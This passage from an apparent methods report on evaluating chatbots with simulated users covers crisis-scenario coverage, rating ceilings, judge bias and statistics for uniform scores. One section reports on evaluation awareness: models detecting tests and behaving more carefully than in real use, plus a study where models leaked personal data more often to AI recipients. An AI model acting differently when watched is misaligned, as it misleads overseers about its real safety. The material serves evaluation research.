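| Sessions in which the patient disclosed suicidal thoughts | 0 |
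| Sessions in which the crisis protocol came into use | 0 |
| Correct crisis responses | 0 out of 0 |

The last row shows the safety result for suicidal patients. Even 16 correct responses out of 16 could still occur with an appreciable failure rate, but 0 out of 0 gives no information about the rate. Reporting "no failures in 48 sessions" would hide the difference between these two results.

The newer version of VERA-MH uses 100 personas, of whom 30 have high risk, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. If the judge finds no sign of risk in a conversation, it marks the chatbot's performance as "not relevant", and the program calculates the scores from the other conversations. This is a good approach because counting conversations without risk as successes would inflate the score. For example, if a chatbot responds well in 120 of 160 conversations that show risk, its score is 75%. Counting another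 40 that show no risk as successes would raise it to 80%.

Only a tenth of the personas have no risk, so a "not relevant" share far above 10% would suggest that many simulated patients did not disclose their risk or that the judge missed it. The share can also rise because the model refused to play a suicidal patient, which happened once in the 90 conversations of the earlier study.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) criticises VERA-MH and similar tests for not treating suicidal thoughts and active planning as separate test conditions. A chatbot might respond well to someone who wishes not to wake up but badly to someone who has chosen a date, and a single total may be too coarse to show the difference. Evaluators could count hints, explicit thoughts and plans separately, and record the turn at which each first appeared.

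### Making the hazard arise

Kuhlmeier and colleagues recommend writing high-risk scripts in advance. A patient might begin with vague hopelessness and progress to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts, and the evaluator would also decide in advance when the chatbot should refer the patient for help. This guarantees that the chatbot faces the high-risk statements, but a script can't respond to what the chatbot says. A compromise would be to let the simulated patient talk freely but require a particular disclosure by, say, the sixth turn. A program could check that the patient made the disclosure and, if not, keep a record of the run and repeat the conversation.

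Human role-players can also make sure that a crisis comes up. Sobowale, Humphrey and Zhao (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, played two young people, one with social anxiety and one with depression, in conversations with five popular chatbots. They steered each conversation until it had covered every item on their checklist, including a crisis. The chatbots received 71 high-quality ratings out of 80 (89%) for avoiding harmful statements and misinformation, but only 31 out of 80 (39%) for monitoring and responding to risk.

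The behavioural-activation study tested a different chatbot, so these results don't show how that one would have done. They do show that a chatbot can avoid saying anything harmful and still handle a crisis badly. Researchers who rate "safety" need to specify whether they are measuring the absence of harmful statements or how well the chatbot handles a crisis.

In a more aggressive test, the simulated patient tries to provoke a failure. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, combined five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six aims, such as seeking help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. The model playing the patient was told to elicit unsafe behaviour and could stop once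 it had succeeded.

Concerning behaviour became more common as conversations went on, especially with simulated patients portrayed as manic or psychotic. Testing single replies would have missed this increase. The method produces many exposures, but its failure rates don't estimate how often the chatbot will fail ordinary patients, because most of them aren't trying to make it fail.

*DistressBench* (2026) uses conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors, so the patient's words draw on professional knowledge. The team keeps half the conversations private so that developers can't train on them. The conversations are still invented, and part of the scoring assumes that the patient can use American crisis services. The paper warns that a high score doesn't justify releasing a chatbot as a mental-health product.

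### When the chatbot recognises the test

Even if the patient discloses everything on the card, the chatbot may detect that it is talking to another model and behave differently. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. If the chatbot is more careful during tests than in real use, the results will overstate its safety.

A model might also treat a patient worse if it recognises that the patient is simulated. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) covers 3,464 interactions in which models handled personal data. Describing the recipient as an AI agent instead of a person multiplied the odds of a leak by 3.7. For a model that leaked data to people 10% of the time, that would mean leaking it to AI agents about 29% of the time. The prompt told the models who the recipient was, so the result doesn't show that they would work it out for themselves.

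Models can recognise many tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The traditional tests covered coding, question answering and misaligned behaviour, and many were easy to recognise from obvious features such as exam-style questions. The figures therefore can't be applied to simulated patients, who at least write in the form of a conversation.

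Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case in which a chatbot recognised that their simulated patient was part of an audit. However, they relied on an automatic judge that read the conversations, so they could have missed suspicions that a chatbot didn't mention. Anthropic makes the same objection to measuring awareness by what models say.

Their simulated patients did seem realistic to clinicians, who gave an average rating of 4.15 out of 5 and called only 1% of the exchanges "clearly artificial". But it is easier for a simulation to seem plausible on its own than to pass for human when compared with a real person. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users in general, human judges compared a real and a simulated dialogue based on the same user profile. They identified the real one over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better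 than chance, when a small model trained for the job did.

### Attempts to make the patient harder to recognise

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran their audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and tests another. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make such audits more realistic. A separate model checks each step and triggers a rewrite if something looks implausible, and the scenarios include added concrete background so that the simulated user has less to invent. For Claude models, the two changes together led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often the tested model's output stated that it was being tested.

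This improvement had a drawback for crisis testing. The researchers had made the opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and moved them later in the conversation, and some models then missed or ignored them. A lower rate of bad behaviour could therefore mean that the model never engaged with the hazard. An evaluator who makes a simulated suicidal patient more natural by making the disclosure vaguer should recount how many conversations still expose the model to the hazard.

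Realistic wording alone may not make a simulated user convincing. An Anthropic Fellows project, *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, gave Petri's simulated user a base model that imitated real people's messages. When a judge compared each opening message with a real one, it chose the simulated one as more realistic 47% of the time, up from 23%; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But the complete conversations were no more convincing than before.

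The judge's reasoning suggested why. Fewer conversations contained unrealistic user behaviour (7%, down from 21%), but the judge still cited the simulated crises' neat storylines. It also treated harmful subjects as suspicious, even in real conversations. An evaluator can make the story messier by adding digressions and abandoned subjects, but can't remove the suicidal disclosure when testing how a chatbot responds to one.

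Starting from real conversations avoids much of this. Williams and colleagues took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information and had a new model write only the next reply. All three of their measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the level in real use. In *protecting well being of users*, Anthropic similarly tests whether Claude can recover after a conversation has started to go wrong, using conversations about suicide and self-harm that users have shared.

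A test that replays a recorded conversation uses the patient's real words, but the patient can't answer the new reply. If the chatbot asks whether she is safe, nobody knows what she would have said. The earlier part of the conversation also reflects the older chatbot's behaviour, and a better one might have asked sooner. Outside researchers usually lack access to a company's records. When Williams and colleagues predicted how often various kinds of misbehaviour would occur, their predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.75 using recent ChatGPT conversations and 2.44 using WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

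## Why ratings bunch at the top of the scale and how to measure better

In the behavioural-activation study, 44 of the 48 sessions received the top safety rating, so a safer chatbot could hardly have scored higher. Ratings from simulated users often bunch at the top in the same way. A team comparing two versions of an assistant may then see almost no difference, even if real users would find one much better.

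### What a ceiling does to a difference

Suppose the quality people experience with assistant A follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1. For assistant B, the mean is 5.6. The questionnaire offers only whole numbers from 1 to 5, so people round to the nearest one, and anyone above 5 has to answer 5.

A rating drops one point below 5 for each rounding boundary (4.5, 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5) that the person's experience falls below. The average rating for A is therefore

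5 − (0.3085 + 0.0668 + 0.0062 + 0.0002) = 4.62,

where the numbers in brackets are the probabilities of falling below each boundary. The same calculation for B gives 4.85.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean | 5.0 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of people answering 5 | 69% | 86% | |
| Mean rating | 4.62 | 4.85 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation of ratings | 0.63 | 0.41 | |

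More than 60% of the difference has disappeared. The standard deviations have also shrunk, but by less, so the difference is harder to detect. At the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), a study would need about 86 ratings of each assistant instead of 44.

Adding personas makes the estimate of 0.23 more precise but no closer to 0.6. People whose experiences were worth 5.2 and 7 both answer 5, so we can't tell from more 5s how many people of each kind there are. If the true means were 7.0 and 7.6, every rating in two panels of 50 would be a 5 about 70% of the time.

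An *ordered probit* model can sometimes recover the lost difference. If 69% of people rate A a 5 and 86% rate B a 5, the estimated means are 0.5 and 1.1 standard deviations above the 4.5 boundary, a difference of 0.6. But the model has to assume the shape of the distribution above 5, where there are no data, and it can't produce an estimate for an assistant that everyone rates 5.

The loss grows quickly as more ratings reach the maximum. Under the same assumptions, the next table shows how much of a small true difference would remain in the average ratings.

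| Ratings at the maximum | Share of a small difference that remains |
|---|---|
| 25% | 89% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 69% | 50% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 99% | 3% |

### Saturation in published studies

In *Preserving What Matters*, Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues (2026) compared newer and cheaper models for writing summaries at the software company ServiceNow. Their language-model judge barely distinguished between the models, which they call *metric saturation*. On summaries of 445 contracts, the average scores of eight models for avoiding hallucination, or invented content, differed by only 0.00225 on a scale from 0 to 1. On public collections of scientific papers, government reports and patents, five models all averaged at least 9.97 out of 10 for the same quality. These scores could be fair, since models may rarely invent things when they summarise, but they are too close together to help anyone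 choose a model.

Some language models give mostly high scores even when much of the work is wrong. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, had language models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Each problem had nine model-written solutions, five of them wrong, so an accurate judge should have given many low scores. Two Qwen3 models put most of their scores near 10, while two GPT-OSS models spread their scores for the same solutions across the scale.

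Persona prompts may also push answers to the top of the scale. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a personality questionnaire. When the models played 30 different characters, 48.2% of the scores for openness to experience were at the maximum, compared with none when they played no character. The characters may not explain the whole difference, because the questionnaire shared a conversation with a behavioural test only in the runs without them. The models were also describing themselves, not rating an assistant. Still, the result is a good reason to check whether a persona prompt raises ratings before relying on them.

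### Finding the cause

The right remedy depends on why the ratings are high, and several causes can operate at once.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| The systems really are good | Ask people to rate some of the same conversations, and check the outcomes | People also give top ratings, and the refunds arrived |
| The tasks are easy | Run a much weaker system on them | The weak system completes them too |
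| The scale is too coarse | Rate the same conversations on a finer scale or in pairs | Ties break, mostly in the right direction |
| The model is lenient | Have it rate a deliberately bad system without a persona | The bad system still scores high |
| The persona card dictates the answer | Rate the same conversations with and without the card | The card raises ratings whatever the system did |
| The software reuses old answers | Compare the raw responses and their identifiers | Repeated ratings are exact copies |

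Scoring a deliberately bad system is probably the best place to start, because it takes little effort and the system clearly shouldn't get a 5. The test works better with several levels of badness. For example, an evaluator could take a successful refund conversation and write three worse versions. In the first, the agent asks for the order number twice. In the second, it promises store credit after the customer has refused it. In the third, it denies the refund and tells the customer to stop wasting its time. If the rating drops only for the third version, it reflects rudeness but not a failure to do the job.

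If a bad system scores low, the rater can use the bottom of the scale. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports a similar check. In most of the study, language models rated human-written reference answers, and average scores on some tasks exceeded 4.5 out of 5. Some of these models then rated real system outputs from AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages. The table combines results for translation and summarisation.

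| Judge | Mean: reference answers | Mean: real outputs | Standard deviation: reference answers | Standard deviation: real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 32B | 4.35 | 3.68 | 0.68 | 1.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 4.42 | 3.35 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.31 | 3.32 | 0.72 | 1.18 |

The judges used more of the scale when the material varied in quality, so the reference answers scored high at least partly because of the answers themselves. The wider spread doesn't show that the judges gave the low scores to the right outputs. Mehrabi and colleagues tested only two of their four tasks this way and left out their fourth judge, Gemma 27B.

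Gemma's scores show how much a model and its prompt can affect leniency. With a basic prompt, it gave human-written answers to questions an average of 2.29 out of 5. With the other prompts, its scores were in the same range as those of the other judges. An average near 5, or near 2, may therefore reflect the rating prompt more than the assistant.

An evaluator can test the persona card by having the model rate a good and a bad conversation with the full card, with a card that omits any description of how the persona reacts, and with no card. If removing a phrase such as "inclined to believe claims of advanced AI" lowers both ratings, part of each rating came from the phrase rather than the conversation. If the ratings stay high without any card, the model itself is probably lenient.

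Identical ratings can also come from a software fault. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) planned to collect three separate ratings for every answer, but the service connecting the study to the models stored the first responses and kept returning them. At first, 99.8% of the repeated ratings were exact copies, which made the judges look consistent. Anand found the fault because the study had logged an identifier for every response.

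### When more points on the scale help

Replacing a five-point scale with a ten-point one is the easiest remedy to try. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested it with 12 judge models and 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had a better and a worse response, according to GPT-4, and the judges rated each response separately. These are the results for the judge that did best on the ten-point scale and the one with the most ties on the five-point scale:

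| Judge and scale | Tied | Better response rated higher | Worse response rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 42.5% | 50.1% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 27.1% | 61.2% | 11.7% |
| InternLM 20B, 1–5 | 69.0% | 16.9% | 14.1% |
| InternLM 20B, 1–10 | 33.8% | 34.3% | 31.9% |

For Llama, the finer scale broke ties in the right direction more than twice as often as in the wrong one. For InternLM, it cut ties by half, but the extra distinctions were no more accurate than chance. An evaluator who looked only at the number of ties would have thought that InternLM had improved more.

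The finer scale didn't make the judges less generous, either. Some gave even the worse responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10.

### Harder tasks and more specific questions

If the tasks are easy, harder ones should bring ratings down from the top of the scale, but a task that every system fails is as uninformative as one that every system completes. Anand selected questions on which systems' scores differed most, using a separate judge for the selection. Differences between systems then accounted for 16.6% of the total variation in scores, compared with 4.1% to 4.5% for random selections from two popular benchmarks. A third benchmark, Arena-Hard, reached 19.2% without this kind of selection.

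A shop could select refund requests the same way, by testing them in a pilot with a good agent and a poor one and keeping those where the ratings differ. Some of those differences will be due to luck, so the shop should run the main study in new conversations. The average rating on the selected requests won't represent ordinary customers, who mostly ask for easier things.

Harder tasks can also lower scores for the wrong reason. Fahimi and colleagues asked five models to summarise several related documents in 100 words. Average scores for avoiding hallucination fell by about 5 points out of 10, but the judge was counting details left out to save space as evidence of invention. The drop therefore did not show that the test had become more sensitive. The model that most often broke the 100-word limit received the highest overall score.

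Their own remedy was to replace general questions with many specific ones. A language model first reads the source document and lists its facts, the questions it answers, and the attributes of the people, organisations and things it mentions. It also marks each fact and question as a main point or a supporting detail. The same list then serves for every summary of that document. The measure for facts is

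(main facts kept / all main facts) × (1 − supporting facts kept / all supporting facts).

A summary that keeps 8 of 10 main facts and 10 of 40 supporting ones scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. The measure for questions has the same form, and the measure for attributes is the share of them that the summary keeps.

The results for two models on the contracts show how much the general scores had missed:

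| Measure (0 to 1) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucination | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Understandability | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Completeness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Facts | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Questions | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attributes | 0.14 | 0.46 |

The specific measures separate the models clearly, but a wider spread does not guarantee a better ranking, and Fahimi and colleagues had no independent judgement of which summaries people preferred. The measure for facts also gives a score of 0 to a summary that includes every detail, which is a strong assumption about what makes a summary good.

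The same approach would suit a refund agent. Instead of asking Maureen how satisfied she is, the evaluator could ask whether the agent told her the refund amount, which card it would go to and when it would arrive. A lenient model should be less likely to answer yes about a date nobody mentioned than to give a high satisfaction rating. But the answers only measure whether the agent gave the information, and a real customer might be satisfied without it or annoyed despite getting it.

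### Choosing between two answers

A rater may prefer one of two assistants even if it would give both the top score. Pairwise comparison avoids this ceiling by having the rater choose between them directly.

It also reduces another problem. Suppose a judge model happens to like the style of assistant B. Asking it about 1,000 more conversations won't remove that liking. Anand defines the reliability of the scores as the share of the variation in systems' average scores that comes from real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, it can't exceed

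σₛ² / (σₛ² + σₛⱼ²),

where σₛ² is the variance due to differences between systems and σₛⱼ² is the variance due to particular judges favouring particular systems. Anand calls this limit a ceiling, but it is different from scores bunching at the top of a scale. Fifty personas played by one model probably face a similar limit, because they share that model's preferences.

For ordinary scores from 0 to 5, the limit with a panel of nine judges was between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the questions. Anand then had four judges compare each of 12 systems against GPT-4o-mini on 24 questions, and the limit rose to 0.99. The advantage of pairwise comparison is smaller than the gap between these figures, because the nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With six current models as judges, the limit for ordinary scores was 0.80 to 0.93. The pairwise test was also small, and the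 95% interval for its limit was 0.93 to 1.00.

Pairwise comparison is also biased, because the judge tends to favor the system it sees first. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw it first than when the judge saw it second. If two assistants were equally good and the evaluator always showed B first, B would win about 54% of the time. This bias is large compared with the improvements that papers report. In 53 published comparisons of win rates that Anand collected, the median improvement was 7.0 points. Only about 16% of the audited papers that used a judge to compare systems controlled for order.

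The bias also varied in size, reaching 25 points for one system, so subtracting 8.6 points from every result wouldn't correct it. The evaluator should run each comparison in both orders and average the results. If the choice changes with the order, the comparison counts as half a win for each assistant.

Even when judges see each pair in both orders, small studies can detect only large differences. With one judge and 30 questions, two systems' win rates against the same opponent had to differ by about 19 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. With 500 questions, they still had to differ by about 10 points.

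A win rate also doesn't measure absolute quality. Assistant B could win 90% of comparisons because it is slightly more polite than A, while both fail to pay the refund. It is therefore sensible to also track at least one outcome that doesn't depend on the comparison, such as completed refunds.

Comparing two assistants with simulated users also requires a rater who sees both conversations. If one persona talks to both assistants, the first conversation again affects the second. A separate rater could read both transcripts instead, but it would be judging another simulated user's experience.

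### Using the model's probabilities

When a language model answers "5", it has first calculated a probability for every possible answer. A *probability-weighted rating* uses all of them:

S = Σ k × p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of the answer k. Suppose that the most likely answer for both assistants is 5. For A, the probabilities are 55% for a 5, 35% for a 4 and 10% for a 3, which gives 4.45. For B, they are 90% for a 5 and 10% for a 4, which gives 4.90. The tie has gone, and the model needed to read each conversation only once.

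Girrbach and colleagues compared this method with ordinary ratings from 1 to 10. They also tried asking the judge whether a response was good and using the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows how often each judge scored the preferred response higher, averaged over ten datasets. The researchers broke ties in the ordinary ratings at random.

| Judge | Ordinary rating | Probability-weighted | Probability of "yes" |
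|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% |

Probability weighting improved three of the five judges by 4 to 6 points. It made Qwen3 14B worse and failed completely with Prometheus, which was trained specifically as a judge but didn't follow the new prompts. The "yes" probabilities tended to bunch near 0 or 1, so this method can produce another ceiling. Anyone using either method has to test it on the particular model first.

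The weighted scores mainly help with ranking. They correlated with reference ratings by people or GPT-4 about as well as ordinary ratings did (0.60 against 0.61 for Llama). Girrbach and colleagues point out that evaluators can stretch the scores over a wider range without changing their order, but this adds no information. It enlarges meaningless differences of 0.02 along with real ones.

The probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty about its own next word, so a 10% probability of a 4 doesn't mean that one customer in ten would answer 4.

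Some commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering may have settled on a number by the time it writes one. In these cases, averaging many ratings of the same conversation gives the same information, but more slowly. Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times on every solution. Although the larger Qwen model's scores clustered near 10, it ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 69% of the time, almost as often as the larger GPT-OSS model (71%). Eight runs generally came within half a point of the 64-run average on the ten-point scale, which is close enough to spot a bad answer but not to separate two systems that differ by a tenth of a point.

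### Converting written reactions into ratings

Another approach is to have the persona respond in words instead of giving a number, then convert the response to a rating. In the study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, the model wrote a reaction to each product, and a program compared the reaction's embedding with the embeddings of reference statements for each point on the scale. A reaction such as "I'd probably try it if it were on offer" might be closest to the statement for 4 and fairly close to the one for 5. If the program gave 10% of the weight to 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the rating would be 4.2.

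The resulting product ranking came close to the human one, which is the most encouraging result for any of these remedies with simulated consumers. However, it concerns whether people would buy personal-care products, a subject on which the model has a lot of text to draw on. An evaluator of AI assistants would have to write new reference statements, and the ratings would depend on how those statements were worded. A good test would be to convert real users' comments into ratings and compare them with the ratings those users gave themselves.

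Converting written reactions into ratings removes the model's habits in choosing numbers, but it can't help if the model praises everything with equal enthusiasm. The simulated user who called both a finished logo and a block of text "perfect" would still produce the same high rating for each.

### Measuring what the user can do afterwards

Son and colleagues avoided ratings by testing whether a solution was useful. They gave a model the original problem and one candidate solution, then asked it to solve a related problem with a known answer. Over repeated attempts, the model should succeed more often with a correct solution than with a wrong one. With GPT-OSS-120B, the chance of ranking a correct solution above a wrong one rose from 71% with ratings to 80% with this method. The larger Qwen model improved by only 2 percentage points.

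On easier, contest-level problems, ratings worked better, scoring 69% against 64% in a test with the smaller GPT-OSS model. The model could often solve the related problem whether or not the solution it had received was good. The same thing would happen if an evaluator judged an AI tutor by whether a simulated student could solve the next exercise. A capable model playing the student may already know how, so the evaluator first has to confirm that the student fails without the tutor.

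For a refund agent, the outcome could be whether the money reached the right card, or whether the customer could say afterwards when it would arrive. Scores on these measures can also bunch near the top, as the telecom scores did near 100%, but an evaluator can check them without relying on the simulated user's opinion.

A simulated user's self-reports are a poor substitute for such measures. Kocielnik and colleagues asked models how they intended to behave and then tested their behaviour, for example by checking whether they would change an answer when someone disagreed. Intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were measured in separate conversations. Giving the models personas raised the correlation across separate conversations only to 0.09.

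The questionnaire itself changed the models' behaviour. Several models hardly ever changed their answers when the questionnaire was in the same conversation, but changed them 75% to 100% of the time when it was in a separate one. An evaluator who wants both questionnaire answers and a measure of behaviour should therefore measure the behaviour first, or give the questionnaire in a separate copy of the conversation.

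### What to check in a pilot

A pilot can expose most of these problems before a team pays for the full study. It needs the assistant under test, a noticeably worse one and a deliberately bad one. Twenty or so personas should be enough to find a severe ceiling, if they include every group that the study will compare. The team should look at:

- **The share of ratings at the maximum**, separately for each assistant and each group of personas. An overall figure of 60% could hide novices who always answer 5 and experts who do so only 20% of the time. At 90%, about four-fifths of a small difference would be lost under the assumptions used earlier.
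- **The categories used**, with the number of answers in each. If every answer is a 4 or a 5, the five-point scale is working as a yes-or-no question.
- **The spread relative to people**, which is the standard deviation of the simulated ratings divided by that of human ratings of the same conversations. A ratio of 0.3 points to the model or the persona card. If people's ratings bunch just as tightly, the more likely causes are the tasks, the scale or genuinely good assistants.
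- **The ratings of the worse and the bad assistant**, which should be lower, and in the right order.
- **The raw responses**, to make sure that none are missing and that repeated ratings aren't copies.

If the bad assistant scores well, the team should first change the rater's model or prompt, because harder tasks won't help a rater that doesn't detect failure. If the bad assistant scores poorly but the other two tie at the top, pairwise comparison or tasks that better separate the assistants are the better options. The team should keep a remedy only if it makes the known faults easier to detect. InternLM's ten-point ratings would have failed that test, even though they had far fewer ties than its five-point ratings.

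## What can be concluded when all the scores are the same

Sometimes every rating in one group of a study is identical. For example, in the April 2025 version of *Superhuman AI Disclosure* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025), simulated StarCraft players rated the toxicity of an AI opponent, meaning how hostile, condescending or excessive it seemed. Expert personas who knew nothing of the AI's superhuman abilities gave it an average of 5.00 out of 5, the worst possible rating, with a standard deviation of 0.00.

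The table shows the averages, with standard deviations in brackets. The less skilled group combines novices and intermediate players.

| Ratings | Undisclosed | Disclosed as superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, less skilled personas | 4.25 (0.55) | 2.45 (0.51) |
| Toxicity, expert personas | 5.00 (0.00) | 2.70 (0.57) |
| Trust, less skilled personas | 2.45 (0.69) | 4.50 (0.51) |
| Trust, expert personas | 1.70 (0.73) | 4.35 (0.59) |

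### Which condition received the 5.00

The experiment had three conditions: a human-level AI, a superhuman AI whose abilities the personas didn't know about, and a superhuman AI whose abilities they did know about. Chua and colleagues assign the score of 5.00 to the superhuman AI with undisclosed abilities in the paper's text, but to the human-level AI in its results table.

For the undisclosed superhuman AI, the table has only an expected value, extrapolated from the chatbot experiment, which is 0.5 points above the human-level figure. For the experts this would be 5.5 on a scale that stops at 5, so it can't be a measurement.

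The disagreement matters because Chua and colleagues also collected toxicity ratings from human participants:

| Condition | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, undisclosed | 3.67 | 0.94 |
| Superhuman AI, undisclosed | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Superhuman AI, disclosed | 2.60 | 1.36 |

If the 5.00 belongs to the human-level AI, the personas' ratings and the human ratings both fell, with the human average going from 3.67 to 2.60. If it belongs to the undisclosed superhuman AI, the personas' ratings fell while the human average rose from 2.00 to 2.60. Until it is known which is correct, the human ratings neither support nor contradict the personas' result.

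The first possibility would also mean that disclosure alone did not cause the fall from 5.00 to 2.70, because the disclosed AI played much faster than the human-level one.

The human averages are uncertain because groups of only three, four and five people could have produced these figures. For example, ratings of 3, 3 and 5 have an average of 3.67 and a standard deviation of 0.94 (dividing by n instead of n − 1). If the person who answered 5 had answered 3, the average would have been 3.00. Still, people disagreed with one another in every condition, while the expert personas in the undisclosed condition never did.

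The paper contains other slips of this kind, such as describing the rise in the experts' trust from 1.70 to 4.35 as a significant decrease. Anyone citing the study should work from the numbers, preferably the raw data.

### The effect size

Chua and colleagues report a standardised difference of d = 5.69 for the experts' toxicity ratings. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The published averages and standard deviations give almost the same figure:

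d = (5.00 − 2.70) / √((0.00² + 0.57²) / 2) = 2.30 / 0.40 ≈ 5.7.

The d is so large partly because the undisclosed ratings had a standard deviation of zero. If it had been 0.57, as it was for the disclosed ratings, d would have been 4.0, which is still very large. The small spread of the disclosed ratings accounts for the rest. With standard deviations like those of the human participants, the same difference of 2.30 points would give a d of about 2.

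Two groups of personas can differ much more in d than in points. The less skilled personas' toxicity ratings fell by 1.80 points, which gives a d of 3.4. The experts' ratings fell by 28% more in points, but their d was 68% larger.

A single answer can also change d a lot. If one of the 20 expert ratings had been a 4 instead of a 5, d would have dropped from 5.7 to 5.2. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the control group alone, which here would mean dividing by zero. The difference of 2.30 points is easier to interpret, as long as the study also reports that one average was at the end of the scale.

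Low variance inflates effect sizes in many studies of language models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) therefore recommends checking whether a pattern persists across prompts, settings and models, and giving less weight to the size or p-value of any single result.

### The Mann–Whitney test

The *Mann–Whitney test* compares every rating in one group with every rating in the other. Its statistic, U, counts the pairs in which the first group's rating is higher, with ties counting as half. The expert comparison had a U of 400.

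Chua and colleagues appear to have used 20 runs per group, because the statistics for their chatbot experiment imply 80 ratings in four groups. If so, the U of 400 is the maximum possible (20 × 20), and every undisclosed rating was higher than every disclosed one.

The published average and standard deviation fit this. Only two sets of 20 whole-number ratings have an average of 2.70 and a standard deviation of 0.57, and neither contains a 5. One has seven 2s, twelve 3s and one 4, and the other has one 1, four 2s and fifteen 3s.

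This test works well with a standard deviation of 0 because it uses only the order of the ratings, but that also means it doesn't measure how far apart they are. If all 20 disclosed ratings had been 4s, U would still have been 400.

If there were no real difference, 40 independent ratings would separate this completely, in either direction, about once in 69 billion experiments. That would be overwhelming evidence of a difference if the ratings came from 40 separate people.

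### Analysis of variance

*Analysis of variance* (ANOVA) compares the differences between group averages with the variation within the groups. The ordinary version assumes that this variation is the same in every group and pools it into one estimate. A group with no variation lowers the pooled estimate, which makes differences involving the other groups look more certain too.

The zero variance in one expert group affects the test of whether disclosure reduced toxicity more for experts than for less skilled personas. Toxicity fell by 2.30 points for experts and 1.80 for the others, a gap of 0.50. With 20 ratings per group, the published standard deviations give F(1, 76) = 5.6 and a p-value of about 0.02. If the zero variance is replaced with the average variance of the other three groups, F falls to 4.2 and the p-value rises to about 0.04.

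Neither p-value matches the one in the paper's table, which is below 0.001, and the mismatch is worse for fairness. Disclosure raised the fairness ratings by 1.90 points for experts and 1.80 for the others, and a difference of 0.10 can't be significant with this many ratings and this much variation. The original analysis may have included the third condition, or the table may give the p-value for disclosure as a whole. Either way, the published averages don't support the claim that expertise strongly changed the effect of disclosure in StarCraft.

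The experts' undisclosed ratings for toxicity were already at the top of the scale, which could have hidden a larger gap. The zero spread in the scores also makes the gap look more certain than it is, and we can't tell from the ratings which distortion matters more.

Chua and colleagues defend using ANOVA because it tolerates moderate departures from a normal distribution, especially when groups are equal in size. That is generally true, but 20 identical ratings are not a moderate departure, and unequal variances are a separate problem.

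*Welch's test* does not assume equal variances. For the experts, it gives a 95% interval of 2.03 to 2.57 points for the difference. All the uncertainty in that interval comes from the disclosed group, because the test treats the other group's average as exactly 5.00, even though a twenty-first run could have scored a 4.

### Correlations and reliability

A correlation divides the *covariance* of two sets of scores, which measures how far they vary together, by the product of their standard deviations:

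r = cov(x, y) / (sₓ × s_y).

If every x is 5, both the top and the bottom of this fraction are 0, so the correlation is undefined. Replacing the missing value with 0 would be wrong, because a correlation of 0 would mean that trust and toxicity ratings both varied but had no linear relationship. We can't tell from these ratings whether experts who found the undisclosed AI more toxic also trusted it less, because every expert persona gave it the same toxicity rating.

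A correlation can be calculated by combining the two conditions, but it would be misleading. The undisclosed experts had high toxicity and low trust ratings, and the disclosed experts had the reverse. Even if the two ratings were unrelated within each condition, the combined correlation would be about −0.85 because of the difference between the conditions alone.

*Reliability* has the same problem. In classical test theory, it is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences:

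reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores.

Reliability coefficients that divide by the variance in scores, such as Cronbach's alpha, are undefined when all the scores are identical, because they become 0/0. Twenty identical answers don't show that a questionnaire is reliable, since a reliable questionnaire has to tell respondents apart and here there were no differences to detect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows a stable maximum reading that reveals little about the water's temperature.

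### Why kappa can be near zero when raters almost always agree

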